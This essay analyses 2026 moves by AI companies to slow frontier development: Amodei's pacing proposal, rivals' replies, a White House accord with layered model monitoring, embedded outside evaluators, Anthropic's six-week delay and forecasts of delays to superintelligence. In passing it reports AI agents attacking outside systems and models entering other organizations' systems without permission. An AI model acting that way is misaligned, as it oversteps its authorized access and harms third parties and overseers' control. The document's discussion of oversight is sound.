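Sam Altman replied within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, and said this had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He called embedded evaluators a great idea and promised that "we will do the same". The blogger Manton Reece, who quotes the reply in a post also called *Pacing the Frontier*, thought the agreement felt big because the two men agree on so little.

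Musk wrote only "Dario is right". His reply is less informative than Altman's because Anthropic is a major customer for his data centers, and he started xAI despite having signed the 2023 letter. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

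Robert Aumann's objection to promises applies to all three replies. A company that meant to keep racing would also want its rivals to slow down, so it would have posted much the same thing. The replies did make it common knowledge that the heads of four leading companies were willing to be seen supporting a slower pace. But none of the three who replied said how much his own company would slow down, or what the others would have to do first.

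Altman was more definite the next day, saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law "to begin the work of providing this confidence" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026). Joe Benton and Amodei had both called the law an obstacle to coordination. All three could be right, because a company doesn't need an exemption to admit auditors, but competitors might well need one to agree to limit their speed.

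In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that the executives wanted to pace AI instead of pausing it because of a "collective fatalism" in the industry. He means the belief that if a technology is possible, somebody will sooner or later invent it. People who believe this will think an indefinite pause is impractical and will ask only for a little more time. If Martin is right, then before anyone replied to Amodei, fatalism had already limited what he and the others thought worth proposing. Amodei does call a pause "infeasible", but he also calls it undesirable, because of AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first.

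Martin also says Anthropic and OpenAI are in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if each would slow down given that assurance, they are in an assurance game, where the September replies could have mattered if the companies had believed them.

### The White House accord

President Trump opposed a slowdown. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that on September 13 he attributed the warnings to "negative forces" making claims about things that wouldn't happen. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI. Vice President JD Vance, more mildly, told reporters that the administration was concerned about AI, but that companies begging for regulation felt to him "a little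 bit like a bit of a Trojan horse".

Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump nevertheless brought the companies to the White House to sign a safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

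The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". It does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On the same day, OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, and the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's agents attacked outside systems.

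The regular meetings may turn out to be the most useful part. Companies that meet repeatedly can compare what each said last time with what it has done since. Charness's students could not do this because they played with changing partners.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies that had promised to embed evaluators did so that autumn. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, the evaluation organization that Benton planned to join, now had access much like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and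 ask them to delay publication.

Dave Karpf had already objected to the idea in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei believes what he says but thinks companies shouldn't set their own pace or choose their own inspectors. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective because the government requires them to be there and can impose large fines. He thinks evaluators without such backing will end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

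Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that if evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that if they earn the same, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

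The terms Anthropic announced in October address part of this, because an evaluator whose reports the company can't veto is harder to silence. They don't remove the temptation of a better-paid job, and a company that invited evaluators can later ask them to leave. Amodei seems to accept that a voluntary arrangement isn't enough, since he wants the law to require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators. Karpf's remaining complaint is that Amodei asks only for rules that would suit Anthropic, which already does most of what they would require.

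Evaluators could help companies coordinate even without the power to punish anyone, if rivals believed their reports. If METR confirmed that Anthropic had delayed a training run, OpenAI wouldn't have to take Amodei's word for it. But a rival that shared Karpf's suspicions would discount METR's report too.

### Anthropic's delay and the others' conduct

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would include a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. He wanted the government to be able to block the training and internal use of dangerous models as well as their release, a broader power than in the bill Anthropic had circulated in October. But the headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, put a delay that Anthropic had already made ahead of his call for regulation.

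Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. A reader pointed out in a reply to the post that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

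| Company | Response to Amodei in September | Steps by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | (made the proposal) | Signed the accord, embedded evaluators, delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, adopted a 14-day wait |
| OpenAI | Agreed and promised to embed evaluators | Signed the accord, made agreements with four outside assessors |
| Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct | Google signed the accord |
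| xAI | Musk wrote that Amodei was right | Signed the accord |
| Meta | None from Zuckerberg among the well-known replies | Signed the accord |

Google, Meta and xAI may have done more than the table shows, since companies don't announce every change to their plans. OpenAI had earlier slowed Astra down, but it still released the model and followed it in November with two more, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

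No Chinese company signed the accord, and Chinese companies kept releasing new models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026), Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for safety, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent. A company can remove such material without slowing down, so Moonshot's choice is no evidence that it would slow its development if American companies did.

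### Six weeks of delay, or two to three days

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up nearly half of its lead. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic put off one training run and continued its other research. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

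Amodei and Lifland could both be right. If the next model comes out six weeks late, Anthropic may lose six weeks of sales while its research falls only a few days behind. But then the delay is weaker evidence of restraint than Amodei suggests, because a company determined to reach superintelligence first could also accept it.

The 14-day wait would have a larger effect because it would apply to every new frontier model. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much each waiting period would delay superintelligence. They explain that even a 60-day wait has a limited effect because researchers would keep using the best model already available, which would be only slightly behind the new one.

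| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | 37 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
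| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |

The two sets of estimates don't confirm each other, because both come from the same model of how AI will speed up its own development. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is large, but every figure in the table is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. To gain that much, companies would need much longer waits, or other limits as well, such as the caps on computing power for AI research that Lifland prefers.

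The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei's September essay amounted to slowing to about 50, when the only sensible thing was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) raises that speed from 50 to 85 after learning of the 14-day wait. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models will follow once AI is improving itself. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, but Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days suggests that the real delay would be less than half as long.

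Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. His proposal depends on one side making a real sacrifice to change what the other expects, an approach that race fatalists consider hopeless. If China still seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing to China.

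Martin also doubts that a large slowdown will happen, because of the money at stake. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. He also cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027. Companies that depend this heavily on investors can withstand a six-week delay more easily than a two-year one.

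### What moved the companies

The companies may have acted because of what insiders said, because of the incidents, because of public pressure, or because it suited them commercially. All four factors were present in the same few months, but each would have left different evidence.

If the statements changed what companies expected of each other, companies should have started to match what others promised or did. Altman's promise of embedded evaluators is the clearest case. He took up a specific idea from a rival's essay within hours and said where he got it, and OpenAI acted on it two months later. OpenAI probably wasn't already about to announce the same thing. However, admitting evaluators doesn't require a company to give up its position in the race, so OpenAI could copy Anthropic without first becoming more confident that Anthropic would hold back.

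Amodei believes this kind of influence is common. He asks new hires who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but suspects that some candidates praise the practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic. Rivals might then think the practice matters more to recruits than it does. In that case, an exaggerated belief would make companies more careful, the reverse of what people fear from race fatalism. Mowshowitz also notes that by staying at the front to set an example, Anthropic also encourages its rivals to build faster.

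The incidents explain OpenAI's decisions about pace better than Amodei's essay does. OpenAI slowed Astra in August, a month before the essay appeared, and Altman's reply shows that its leaders had been discussing pacing for weeks. Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Executives at several companies could have reached the same conclusion from the same events without persuading one another. The incidents would then be a common cause, like the fall in farm prices in the bank example.

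The incidents may have made AI companies more willing to slow down in general without determining which of them acted. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents during testing. Anthropic and OpenAI then took the most visible steps, but Meta, despite its disclosure, did no more in public than Google or xAI. Anthropic's delay also wasn't prompted by a new incident.

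Public pressure could explain the timing of September's events. Berkowitz writes that Amodei's essay arrived amid "a sudden surge of public and congressional outrage" after Coxon's resignation. Pressure also helps explain why a president who had called the danger exaggerated held a signing ceremony about it two weeks later. At the ceremony, Mark Zuckerberg talked about building public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But more than a thousand employees had signed the July statement before the outrage began, and OpenAI had already slowed Astra. Anthropic announced its delay in late November, when the public was paying less attention but the midterm elections had made strict legislation more likely. The company may have hoped to influence that legislation.

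Most of the sacrifices were small, which fits a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate economic power in Anthropic. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone selling shares. A leader gains if everybody slows down together, because the others are then less likely to overtake it. This motive explains Altman's agreement less well, unless he hoped that Anthropic would slow down more than OpenAI did. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its own stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu reports that OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, which would make the delay a smaller sacrifice than it sounds.

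Share prices offer a little evidence about what investors thought a slowdown would cost. AI shares fell in the days after Amodei's September essay, when investors had to consider an industry-wide slowdown. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on November 30, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed its own model, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters. Investors evidently didn't regard the six-week delay as a serious loss, and some may have liked the prospect of a safer company or of rules that its rivals would find harder to meet. One morning's trading isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities, particularly since the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 only the week before.

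Anthropic embedded evaluators and delayed a model even after Trump had made clear that he opposed rules that would hamper its rivals. It would have had little reason to do either if, as Vance suspected, it had acted only to win such rules. This counts against Vance's suspicion but does not show that Anthropic's motives were purely altruistic, since it could still have been trying to impress customers, recruits and the next Congress.

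Nothing in these months shows fatalist talk making itself true, and one event counts somewhat against it. The July statement, which Amodei signed, described the pressure on each company not to slow down alone. Four months later, his company, Anthropic, announced that it had done so. Insiders' talk about the pressure had not made even a short delay impossible. A fatalist could answer that Anthropic held back only as much as competition allowed, and Lifland's estimate of two to three days lends that answer some support.

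Anthropic expects to start pretraining in January, and its rivals' actions around then will be more informative than their replies in September. If OpenAI or Google delays a training run and cites Anthropic's delay, with no new incident or scandal to respond to, that will be good evidence that one company's restraint can change another's conduct. If they instead use the time to catch up, Kaplan's doubts about stopping alone will look better founded. Private messages from September would also help, as private messages did with the founding of OpenAI. They could show whether OpenAI's leaders worried mainly about their own agents or about Anthropic in the weeks before Altman agreed to slow down.
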